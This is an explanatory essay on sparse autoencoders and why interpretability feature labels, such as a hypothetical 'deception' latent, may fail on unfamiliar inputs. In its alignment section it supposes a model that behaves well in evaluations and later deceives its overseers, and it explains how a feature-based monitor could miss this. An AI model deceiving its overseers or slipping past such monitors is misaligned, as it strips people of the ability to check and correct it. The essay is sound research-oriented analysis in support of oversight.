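# Why it is hard to rule out that sparse features activate on unfamiliar inputs, and why this matters for AI alignment

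## Sparse features, gates and unfamiliar inputs

A sparse feature of a neural network is an internal unit that is zero on most inputs and positive on a few. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations a trained network has learned, use these features to describe what a language model represents as it processes text. They collect passages that activate a feature and name it after what those passages share. Because the name is based on a sample, the feature might activate on unfamiliar inputs where the name does not apply, or stay at zero where it does. This is hard to rule out, and it matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because some proposals for checking a model's safety depend on the names being right.

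### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

Most work in the field assumes that the properties a model represents correspond to directions in the model's activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) express this as a sum. If two features are present with strengths s₁ and s₂, and their directions are v₁ and v₂, the activation vector is s₁v₁ + s₂v₂. The classic example uses the vectors that models assign to single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*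 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that the strong form of the assumption, on which every concept is a direction, is false for some models. The term "feature" also has no agreed definition, and Elhage and colleagues considered three before loosely adopting one. The working definition is a property that the network represents, usually taken to be a direction.

A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 numbers and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the networks stored more than five along directions that were not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition.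 Superposition causes interference, meaning that the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. Rare features cause less interference because they are seldom present.

Superposition is one suspected reason why single neurons are poor units of description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

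### The gate

The simplest gate is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, whose output is

max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is the bias, a single number. The unit outputs w·x + b if that sum is positive. Otherwise it outputs exactly zero and contributes nothing to later computation. A negative bias sets a threshold, so the output is zero unless x extends far enough in the direction of w.

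A unit's activation region is the set of activation vectors that switch it on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that for a ReLU unit with non-zero weights, this region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space extends without limit away from its boundary, so it includes the sampled vectors on that side and also vectors farther out than any the sampled text produced.

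### Sparse autoencoders

To pull features out of superposition, researchers train a second, much smaller network on the activation vectors of the first. This is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each entry fᵢ is a latent, and dᵢ is its direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. W is a table of weights with one row per latent, b now holds one bias per latent, and c is a constant vector that centres the data. Once c is folded into the biases, every latent is a ReLU unit of the kind above. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers prefer "latent" to "feature" here because "feature" already has too many meanings. Keeping the two terms separate also helps because a latent is only a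 candidate for something the model itself represents.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make this loss small, on average, over a large sample:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term measures how much the rebuilt vector differs from the original. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without this penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its training data without separating anything. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Training favours rebuilding the sampled vectors accurately with little activity. No term in the loss refers to meaning, but researchers hope that training will produce latents with a clear meaning.

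Later designs change the gate. A plain ReLU latent often gets a slightly positive score when its feature is absent, so it fires weakly when it should not. Lowering the bias would stop this, but it would also understate the feature's strength when the feature is present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each latent its own positive threshold θ. The JumpReLU gate outputs zero for any score below θ and leaves scores above it unchanged. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduced the Gated SAE, which uses one calculation to determine whether a latent is on and another to estimate how strongly. When the two calculations share their weights, the result is equivalent to JumpReLU.

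Top-K instead keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero, so whether a latent is on depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. A latent can turn off even if its score stays the same, because k others now score higher. Zhang and colleagues show that a Top-K latent's activation region need not be a half-space and can consist of several separate pieces.

Some language models have larger gates, which switch on whole blocks of computation rather than single numbers. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into blocks, called experts, and a router acts as the gate, choosing only a few of them to run on each token. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes the usual method. The router multiplies the activation vector by a table of weights to get one score per expert, keeps the K highest scores, and converts them into shares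 that add up to one. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by those shares. Many routers also add random noise to the scores before the selection, which, according to the review *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), keeps the model from relying on a handful of experts too early. Running only a few experts saves computation. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, neurons specialised for German do not need to run on French text.

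### Labels, and two ways for them to fail

After training, a latent is a row of weights with no label. To label it, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the latent's value at every token, and collect the passages where the value was highest. A person or another language model then writes the label, a short description of what these passages have in common. In the study that introduced the Gated SAE, raters who were authors or their colleagues judged whether they could explain the behaviour of each of 342 latents from two models, in particular on its highest activating examples.

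An obvious weakness of the method is that it relies mostly on the strongest activations. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, many neurons had a single "primary" feature that accounted for nearly all their strongest activations, while a mixture of other features accounted for the weaker ones. A label based on the strongest examples would describe only the primary feature. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to treat such descriptions as hypotheses until someone has tested them, and complain that the field has often failed to do so.

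An invented latent will serve as a running example. It fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens of web text. Its strongest examples are a con artist's letter, a scene in a novel where a husband lies about his debts, and a guide to spotting fraudulent emails, so it is labeled "text about deceiving someone". A latent is usually called dead if it never fired on the data examined. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. The invented latent would fire about 100 times over that many tokens, so it is rare but far from dead.

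The label fails when the latent activates on text that has nothing to do with deceiving anyone (a false activation) or stays at zero on text about deceiving someone (a missed activation). Zhang and colleagues describe the same errors using two sets, the points to which the concept applies and the activation region. An error is any point that lies in one set but not the other.

A small calculation shows both. In this example, the activation vector has only two numbers, and the latent has weights w = (0.8, 0.6) and bias b = −2.

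| Input | x | w·x + b | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con artist's letter, in the sample | (3, 1) | 2.4 + 0.6 − 2 = 1.0 | 1.0 | correct |
| Bread recipe, in the sample | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.6 | 0 | correct |
| Unfamiliar text, no deception | (0, 4) | 0 + 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 | 0.4 | false activation |
| Unfamiliar text about a deception | (1.5, 1) | 1.2 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.2 | 0 | missed activation |

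Someone who had seen only the letter and the recipe would have no reason to doubt the label. A JumpReLU gate with θ = 0.5 would remove the false activation in the third row but would not change the fourth. It would also remove the activation for any genuine case that scored between 0 and 0.5.

### Three senses of "unfamiliar"

Machine learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source than the training data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) traces the problem of generalising to such inputs to a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Goodman made up the colour "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, so the observations alone do not favour one word over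 the other.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the standard distinction between covariate shift, a change in which inputs appear, and semantic shift, a change in which answer goes with a given input. This distinction is too coarse for a latent, because the gate operates on activation vectors, not texts. At least three things can be new.

An input may be unfamiliar because its language, format or task did not appear in the sample. If researchers labelled the deception latent on web text, for example, a log of messages between software agents arranging a shipment might be unfamiliar. For large models, it is often hard to tell whether an input is new, since few people know what was in the training data.

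An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines common features in a new way, as in a lullaby about tax law that contains a chess problem. A dictionary of 131,072 latents allows about 375 trillion triples. Assuming 20 active latents in each, eight billion activation vectors would cover fewer than 3 per cent of those triples, even if none repeated. Most of the triples would make no sense in any text, but many sensible ones must be missing too, and several features that don't activate a latent individually can together push it over its threshold.

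Finally, the activation vector itself may be new, meaning that no sampled input produced it or anything close to it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, argue for extending "out-of-distribution" from inputs to these internal states. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on simple, typo-free stories, fitted SAEs to its layers, and then added typos to the stories, at most one per word. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 per cent more distinct latents fired in the sixth layer than on clean text, averaged over 50 stories. They excluded Top-K autoencoders, which cap the number of active latents and so could not have shown a rise per token. They call the extra latents spurious, but they counted how many fired without checking each one against a label. The result therefore shows that unusual inputs open more gates, but not how many of those openings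 were false activations.

An input can be unfamiliar in one of the three senses but not in another. A story full of typos looks ordinary to a human reader but still produces unusual activation vectors. A model might convert an unfamiliar dialect into much the same vectors as standard English within its first few layers, and a feature's label could then still be accurate. A model in a new environment might also misbehave while its activation vectors stay within the usual range.

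### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers most fear situations that testing did not contain. A model might behave well in every evaluation and later deceive its overseers when it has an opportunity that no evaluation offered. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would help show that a model will never "deliberately deceive", and they added that safety claims need explanations of the mechanism that hold both on and off distribution. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a specific feature as one use of a good dictionary. The deception latent would be an obvious choice to monitor. However, its label is based on web text about con artists and unfaithful husbands, while an overseer would most need it when the model is deceiving the overseer.

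## What it means for a feature to be what it appears to be

Someone who labels a hypothetical latent "text about deceiving someone" may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that, in the sampled text, the latent fires on passages about deception and little else. A stronger claim is that it fires on exactly such passages in any text, including kinds that nobody sampled. The person may also mean that later layers of the network use the latent's direction to handle deception, for instance when the model answers a question about whether a character is lying.

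The label could be right about the sample but wrong about other inputs. Suppose the deceivers in the sample are all people who flatter or hurry their victims, no honest person in the sample writes this way, and the latent responds to the flattering, hurrying language. In a log of software agents arranging a shipment, the latent would stay at zero when one agent reports a false stock count as a bare number, and it would fire when another writes "urgent, please trust this figure" about a true count.

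The belief about the network could also be wrong. Later layers might use the latent's direction only to predict the next words of a wheedling letter, while another direction encodes that a statement is false. Setting the latent to zero would then change the model's choice of words but not its answer to "Is the writer lying?"

A latent could match deception on all possible text without any later layer using it, much as a thermometer can track the temperature of a room without being wired to the heating. Or the network might use the latent's direction to handle deception, but treat an honest log as deceptive. The latent would then correctly show how the network is processing the log, even though the log is honest. Accuracy is enough for someone who only wants to detect deception, but predicting what a model will do requires knowing what it uses.

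### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues give precise definitions for discussing accuracy. Let X be the set of activation vectors that count as data, and let C be the part of X to which a concept applies. Let θ be the part of X on which a latent fires. For a group of latents, θ is the part of X where all of them fire. μ(A) is the probability that a vector drawn at random from the data falls in the set A.

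The weakest match is detection, which requires that the latent miss essentially none of the concept:

μ(C \ θ) = 0

Here C \ θ means the points in C but not in θ. The condition is easy to satisfy, because a latent that fires on every token of every text detects deception, along with unrelated topics such as gardening.

Separation requires θ and C to coincide within the data. The latent must fire on every point in C and on no other point in X. When the match is imperfect, the separation error adds up the two kinds of mistake:

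e_sep = μ(θ \ C) + μ(C \ θ)

The first term is the probability of a false activation and the second is the probability of a missed one.

Approximation replaces the data with the whole space of possible activation vectors. Let θ̃ be the latent's full activation region, and let ν be a probability measure that can give weight to places where there are no data. The latent approximates C to within ε if

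e_app = ν(θ̃ \ C) + ν(C \ θ̃) ≤ ε

The two-number latent with weights (0.8, 0.6) and bias −2 shows how much these standards can differ. Suppose the data consist of the con artist's letter at (3, 1) and the bread recipe at (1, 1). The latent fires on the letter and not on the recipe, so its separation error is zero. In the square of vectors whose two entries lie between 0 and 4, the latent fires on about 74 per cent of the area, and the letter is the only data point in that region. The rest of the region does not affect the separation error because μ gives it no weight. Moving the boundary anywhere between the letter and the recipe would change the size of the empty region but leave the separation error at zero. Large empty regions are normal because the activation region of a ReLU latent is a half-space.

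Approximation does count the empty region, but how heavily depends on the choice of ν. If ν is uniform over the square, a single point like the letter has no weight, and a dead latent gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues point out this problem and suggest a mixture, ν = αμ + (1 − α)π, in which π is a distribution of test points in the empty regions. Suppose π is uniform over the square and everything except the letter counts as free of deception. With α = 0.5, a dead latent does better than the working one, with an error of 0.25 compared to 0.37, but raising α to 0.8 changes the errors to 0.40 for the dead latent and 0.15 for the working one. The right weights depend on which unfamiliar inputs the model will meet and how often, and usually nobody knows this.

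Zhang and colleagues tried this on real data, using photographs from Imagenette, which has ten classes, and sentences from Yelp reviews. They generated artificial vectors that resembled the real ones in length and general direction but lay outside the cloud of data. When these made up 20 per cent of the weight, only 2.2 per cent of them fell inside the activation regions selected for the Imagenette classes, and 0.6 per cent for Yelp. This is encouraging, but less so than it looks, because the regions belonged to combinations of latents chosen partly for keeping such points out. The researchers also warn that vectors in random directions may be easier to exclude than near misses. Giving the artificial points more weight also raised the error of ReLU autoencoders on real Imagenette data from 0.041 to 0.066.

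A label can look much better than it is even when no input is exotic. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and 168,964 tokens sorted by first letter. For each letter they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. Only 5 per cent of these latents matched their letter even by a loose standard. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A language model looked at 30 tokens that activated the latent and 30 that did not, and wrote a short rule to tell them apart. On held-out tokens the rule scored 0.93, but over the whole test vocabulary its F1 score was 0.55. (F1 combines the share of the rule's picks that are right with the share of the right tokens that it picks, and equals 1 only if both are perfect.)

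Part of the drop occurs because the held-out test contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of their true proportions. Suppose a latent fires on 4 per cent of tokens, and a rule picks 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. On a test split evenly between tokens that activate the latent and tokens that don't, F1 is 0.95. On the whole vocabulary, wrong picks outnumber right ones and F1 falls to 0.60. The deception latent fires on 1 token in 100,000, so with the same two rates fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the rule's picks would activate it.

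### One neuron, several meanings

The best-known case of a label failing on new data predates sparse autoencoders for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences through it from four datasets: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the 768 numbers that the final layer produced and treated each position as a neuron.

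Neuron 221's strongest examples suggested a different label in each dataset. On the Quora questions, it looked like a neuron for songs, because the examples were questions about the meaning of a song by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash. On one of the Wikipedia collections, they were sentences that began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they were descriptions of a character taking something out of a coat or a briefcase.

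To find out how common this was, the researchers picked 25 neurons at random and had two annotators look for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. The annotators also looked for patterns in 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences and in the top ten sentences for each of 33 random directions. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how the researchers had selected them.

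| What the annotators saw | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Across the four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The result for random directions is arguably more damaging. A random direction has no special role in BERT, yet its top sentences had as clear a theme as those of a neuron. A clear theme is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction for anything.

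Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. Each dataset occupied its own part of BERT's activation space, so distinctly that a linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. Sentences in the same neighbourhood tend to be similar, so almost any direction will yield ten sentences with something in common. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One recorded 23 patterns across 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns across 25.

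Some directions kept part of their meaning across datasets. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each token's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's value increased. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23 to 30 per cent of token-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but most of the trends found in one dataset were absent from at least one of the others.

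The risk of labelling from the strongest examples in a single body of text also applies to sparse autoencoders, but these numbers don't measure their failure rate. A BERT neuron has no gate, so it has some value on every sentence, and every dataset will have ten sentences that activate it most strongly. A sparse latent for songs could be zero on all of Wikipedia, which would leave nothing there to mislabel.

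An obvious remedy is to collect more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this in a study of neurons that promote one specific next token. Its examples come from the Pile, a large mixture of smaller datasets, and each set of top examples draws on at least two of them. The paper argues that consistent behaviour is stronger evidence under these conditions, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest values arose only in one kind of text. Two datasets is also a small number, since neuron 221 showed a third meaning when a third dataset was examined.

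### When firing on something new is correct

A feature's label sometimes holds on new kinds of input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders' training data contained only text, but one latent that fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge also fired when the researchers gave the model photographs of it.

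The photographs were a new kind of input for the dictionary but presumably not for Claude 3 Sonnet, which accepts images as well as text. As with the unfamiliar dialect, the model may already have produced similar activation vectors for the photographs and the related text, and that similarity would be enough to activate the latent on both. So the result is good evidence that a label can remain accurate when the kind of input changes, but weaker evidence about inputs that are new to the model itself.

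It also shows a difficulty with the definition of approximation. If C contains only the sampled text about the bridge, every activation on a photograph counts as an error. A latent with no errors by that standard would activate only on the sampled text, which would make it useless for monitoring. To count activations on photographs as correct, someone has to decide in advance that the concept includes photographs.

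Whether an activation is false depends on the latent's label, and for some latents the right label is hard to decide. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and also on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. The image activations are false if the label is "backdoors in software" but correct if it is "devices for secret access or surveillance". The sampled text might fit both labels equally well.

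Targeted tests can rule out some interpretations. Another latent fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. Templeton and colleagues found that it also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on attempts to divide by zero, but not on typos in English prose. "Errors in code" therefore fits better than "typos" or "Python bugs". The researchers did not show that the latent covers every kind of error in code, and they suspect that many other latents represent different kinds.

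Coverage was also the weak point when Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on Imagenette without any pictures of one class, the tench (a freshwater fish). They then looked for combinations of latents that would still pick out tench. The best combination of ReLU latents reached an F1 of 0.74. When it fired, the picture was a tench 94 per cent of the time, but it fired on only 61 per cent of the tench pictures. Tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate, so the results might be worse for other classes.

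Researchers often call these two measures specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent fires) and sensitivity (whether the latent fires when the concept is present). Templeton and colleagues had much better evidence for specificity than for sensitivity. For each of four latents with straightforward labels, they took about 1,000 activations and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the label. The text fitted well for all the strongest activations and less well for weaker ones. These examples came from the data used to train the dictionary, so they support the label on familiar text.

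Sensitivity was harder to measure, partly because it is difficult to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. As a basic check, the researchers tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each language. They left a proper measurement to future work. If the deception latent had low sensitivity, it would fail to fire on some passages involving deception, and a list of passages on which it did fire would not show these failures.

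### Whether the network uses the feature

Even a latent with perfect specificity and sensitivity might have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change the latent's value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Fixing a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. In both cases, the label was based only on text that activated the latent, yet it correctly predicted what would happen when the latent was forced on in a context where it had been off.

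This is evidence of a connection between the direction and the output. However, no observed text produced a value ten times the maximum, and later layers may respond to it in ways they never respond to ordinary values. The result also doesn't show that the model normally relies on this direction when it discusses the bridge.

Setting an active latent to zero comes closer to testing how the model ordinarily uses it. Templeton and colleagues did this with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Reaching the answer, Sacramento, requires knowing that Bryant played for a team in Los Angeles, which is in California. The five latents whose removal most weakened this answer had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was instead about the team's biggest rival, removing the California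 and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as one would hope.

In this example, how strongly a latent activated was a poor guide to its effect on the answer. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method gave less clear results on some other prompts. Still, the example shows that a latent can be strongly active on a text and contribute little to the answer.

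### Features of the data and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers think the problem starts earlier, with studying activation vectors without looking at how the network uses them. The network computes these vectors from text, which contains many regularities that the network may never have learned to use. A method that searches the vectors for structure could return those regularities as features of the network.

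Suppose a network represents blue, red, square and circle along four perpendicular directions, and later layers read colour and shape separately. The data contain blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An autoencoder with four latents could learn one latent for each property. If all directions have length 1, each object would then activate two latents with strength 1, for a total activity of 2. The autoencoder could instead learn one latent for each kind of object, and each object would then activate a single latent with strength √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the vectors perfectly, so the penalty on activity favours the second.

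The dictionary's labels would be flawless on the data. The "blue square" latent would activate on all the blue squares and nothing else. But the network doesn't use "blue square" as a unit, and a blue triangle exposes the difference. Suppose each latent's weights point along its own direction. A blue circle then gives the blue-square latent a score of 0.71 before the bias, so the bias must be −0.71 or lower to keep the latent off. A blue triangle gets the same 0.71 from its colour, so it activates neither the blue-square latent nor the blue-circle one. No latent in the dictionary activates, even though the later layers read "blue" exactly as before.

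Activation vectors can also contain by-products. For example, a layer of ten ReLU units might serve only to approximate the square of a number, which the next layer reads as a single weighted sum of the ten outputs. The outputs also vary in ways that don't affect this sum, and decomposing the activations alone cannot show which variations the next layer reads. In this toy network, one could find out by inspecting the next layer's weights, but in a large model, thousands of such computations may overlap in the same units.

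However, someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B might still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Defenders of activation-based methods also point out that researchers can check whether a feature belongs to the model, for example through interventions like those on the bridge latent. But the best direction for reading a property is not always the best one for changing it. An intervention could also have the expected effect because it alters something else that the model does use.

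Another check is to repeat the analysis where there is nothing to find. Researchers can train a probe (a simple classifier that takes activation vectors as input) on random answers and see whether it still does well. They can also replace the network's weights with random numbers and train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite, applied autoencoders to such networks. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. One with random weights has learned nothing from text, so if its latents have sensible labels, those labels must result from the text and the method.

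Sparse autoencoders have done better when the baseline is the model's own neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons from the same model, using Claude 3 Opus to write an explanation of each and then predict its activations on held-out text from that explanation. The predictions were significantly better for the latents. This is a good reason to study latents rather than neurons, but it doesn't show how much of the latents' clarity comes from what the model has learned. Even a network with random weights represents different words with different vectors, so a latent could fire on the word "bridge" wherever it appears. The label "the word 'bridge'" would then be accurate even though the network had learned nothing about bridges.

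## Why training leaves a gate undetermined outside the data

A label can be right about every sampled text and wrong about other texts because training may never have settled where the latent switches on. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The training loss depends only on how a gate responds to the training inputs.
2. Many different gate settings respond to those inputs in the same way.
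3. Nothing else in training picks the setting that would be right on other inputs.

If all of these hold, a latent's behaviour on an unfamiliar input is partly an accident of its random starting weights.

For example, suppose the inputs are two-number vectors (x₁, x₂), and x₂ is zero in every training vector. Unit A outputs max(0, x₁ − 1), so it fires when x₁ is above 1. Unit B outputs max(0, x₁ + 5x₂ − 1), so it fires when x₁ + 5x₂ is above 1.

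| Vector | In the training data? | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 4 |
| (2, −1) | no | 1 | 0 |

More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two units, because their outputs are identical on all of it, and so is any loss computed from those outputs. Which unit is right on other inputs depends on the concept. If only x₁ tracks the concept, B activates wrongly at (0, 1) and fails to activate when it should at (2, −1). If x₂ carries the same concept in some new kind of text, A fails instead.

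Real activation vectors are rarely this flat, but they often vary much less in some directions than in others. If x₂ stayed between −0.01 and 0.01 in the data, the scores of A and B would never differ by more than 0.05 there, yet they would differ by 5 at (0, 1). The data would favour one unit over the other only weakly.

For sparse autoencoders, the first premise follows from the loss, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, does not explicitly constrain where the boundaries lie in regions away from the observed vectors. The second premise holds wherever the data vary little in some direction. The third premise is the one worth debating, but its importance depends on how much of the space is undetermined.

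### How far an activation region extends

The activation region of a ReLU latent is a half-space, so it has no outer edge. At distance t from the origin along a unit vector u, the latent's score is t(w·u) + b. If w·u is positive and b is negative, the latent fires at every distance beyond −b/(w·u). For the two-number deception latent, with weights (0.8, 0.6) and bias −2, this distance is 2.5 along the first axis and 3.3 along the second. Half of all directions have a positive w·u, so a long enough vector in a random direction would activate about 8,192 latents in a dictionary of 16,384.

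Using several latents together shrinks the region but leaves it unbounded. Zhang and colleagues combined up to 20 latents to pick out a class of photographs, counting a photograph only if it activated all of them. Each image vector had 768 numbers, so it could move in at least 748 independent directions without changing any of the 20 scores, and the region still extends without limit. Bounding a region in 768 dimensions takes at least 769 half-spaces.

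These regions are also open on one side in trained autoencoders. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the data were overlapping clusters of points in a plane. The region that covered an inner cluster also included 92 to 95 per cent of the neighbouring cluster farther out. The region that covered the outer cluster included 70 to 73 per cent of the inner one.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for whole classifiers. ReLU units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many. From then on no unit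 switches on or off, and the gap between the leading class's score and the others grows linearly with α. The network's last step converts scores into probabilities, so the growing gap drives the leading class's probability towards 1. For example, if two classes have scores 2α and α, the leading class's probability is 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.99995 at α = 10.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have the same weights in the final region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond to an input's distance from stored training points. Far from all these points, every unit's output is close to zero, and the classes get nearly equal probabilities. The high confidence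 therefore comes from the shape of the ReLU gate, and a gate based on distance would avoid it.

Training can also reduce a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalised confident answers on them. Confidence fell both on noise and on photographs from datasets not used in training. In terms of the three premises, the noise images became training inputs, and part of their effect spread to inputs outside the training set.

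### Vectors of fixed length

An obvious objection is that language models do not produce arbitrarily long vectors. Many transformers rescale each activation vector to a standard length before passing it to the next computation. A latent that reads the rescaled vectors only ever receives points on a sphere, and its half-space shrinks to a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. (The objection does not help a latent that reads the vectors before rescaling.)

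Suppose the vectors and the latent's weights both have length 1, there are 768 dimensions, and the latent fires when w·x is above 0.1. For a random direction, w·x is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. The threshold is 2.8 times that, so the cap contains about 0.3 per cent of all directions. In a dictionary of 16,384 such latents, a random direction would activate about 45, which is in the range one might expect for ordinary text. If the direction meant nothing, all 45 activations would be false.

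The result is very sensitive to the threshold. At 0.2, only about 1 random direction in 100 million activates a given latent, and almost none activates any latent in the dictionary. So rescaling can remove most of the problem for random directions if the thresholds are high enough.

However, a real unfamiliar text passes through the same earlier layers as any other text, and those layers produce vectors in only part of the space rather than in random directions. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) cites work showing that the vectors inside transformers lie in narrow cones, so even texts with different meanings have vectors at small angles to one another.

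Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how a shared direction affects a gate. Let μ be the average activation vector. Apart from the bias, a latent's score splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Each activation vector is the sum of the mean μ, which is the same for every input, and a deviation from μ, which varies. Simon and colleagues measure the relative size of the two parts by γ, the length of μ divided by the typical spread of the vectors around it. This ratio is below 1 in GPT-2 and about 15 in the protein model AlphaFold3. When γ is high, many latents in an untrained autoencoder fire on every input because their weights point with μ, and many others fire on none because their weights point against it.

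An unfamiliar input probably shares the average component, μ, in which case the cap calculation can be far too low or far too high. Suppose μ is short and contributes 0.08 to a latent's score. The rest of the vector then needs to add only 0.02 to reach the threshold of 0.1, and nearly 30 per cent of random variations would do so, instead of 0.3 per cent. If μ contributes −0.08, fewer than one in a million would. Subtracting μ from the vectors before training removes this effect only for text with the same average as the training data. The calculation also leaves out the many familiar features that an unfamiliar text usually contains, whose contributions can add up in an unrelated latent's score.

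### What else could settle the boundary

The third premise is that nothing in training other than the loss picks the right setting. Plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, partly supports this premise. At each step, it changes a unit's weights by adding a multiple of each input, because the slope of the loss with respect to w is the slope with respect to the score, times x. If x₂ is zero in every training vector, the second weight never changes, so if it starts at 5, it is still 5 at the end. In general, any part of w perpendicular to all the training inputs keeps its random starting value.

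The same reasoning applies to the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, whose inputs are the activation vectors of a finished model and do not change as the autoencoder trains. Billions of these vectors usually vary at least a little in every direction, so training leaves few weights completely unchanged. But learning is slow in directions where they vary little. In a simple linear model, an error in a weight shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of the variation along its direction, so a direction with a hundredth of the usual variation takes 10,000 times as long to learn.

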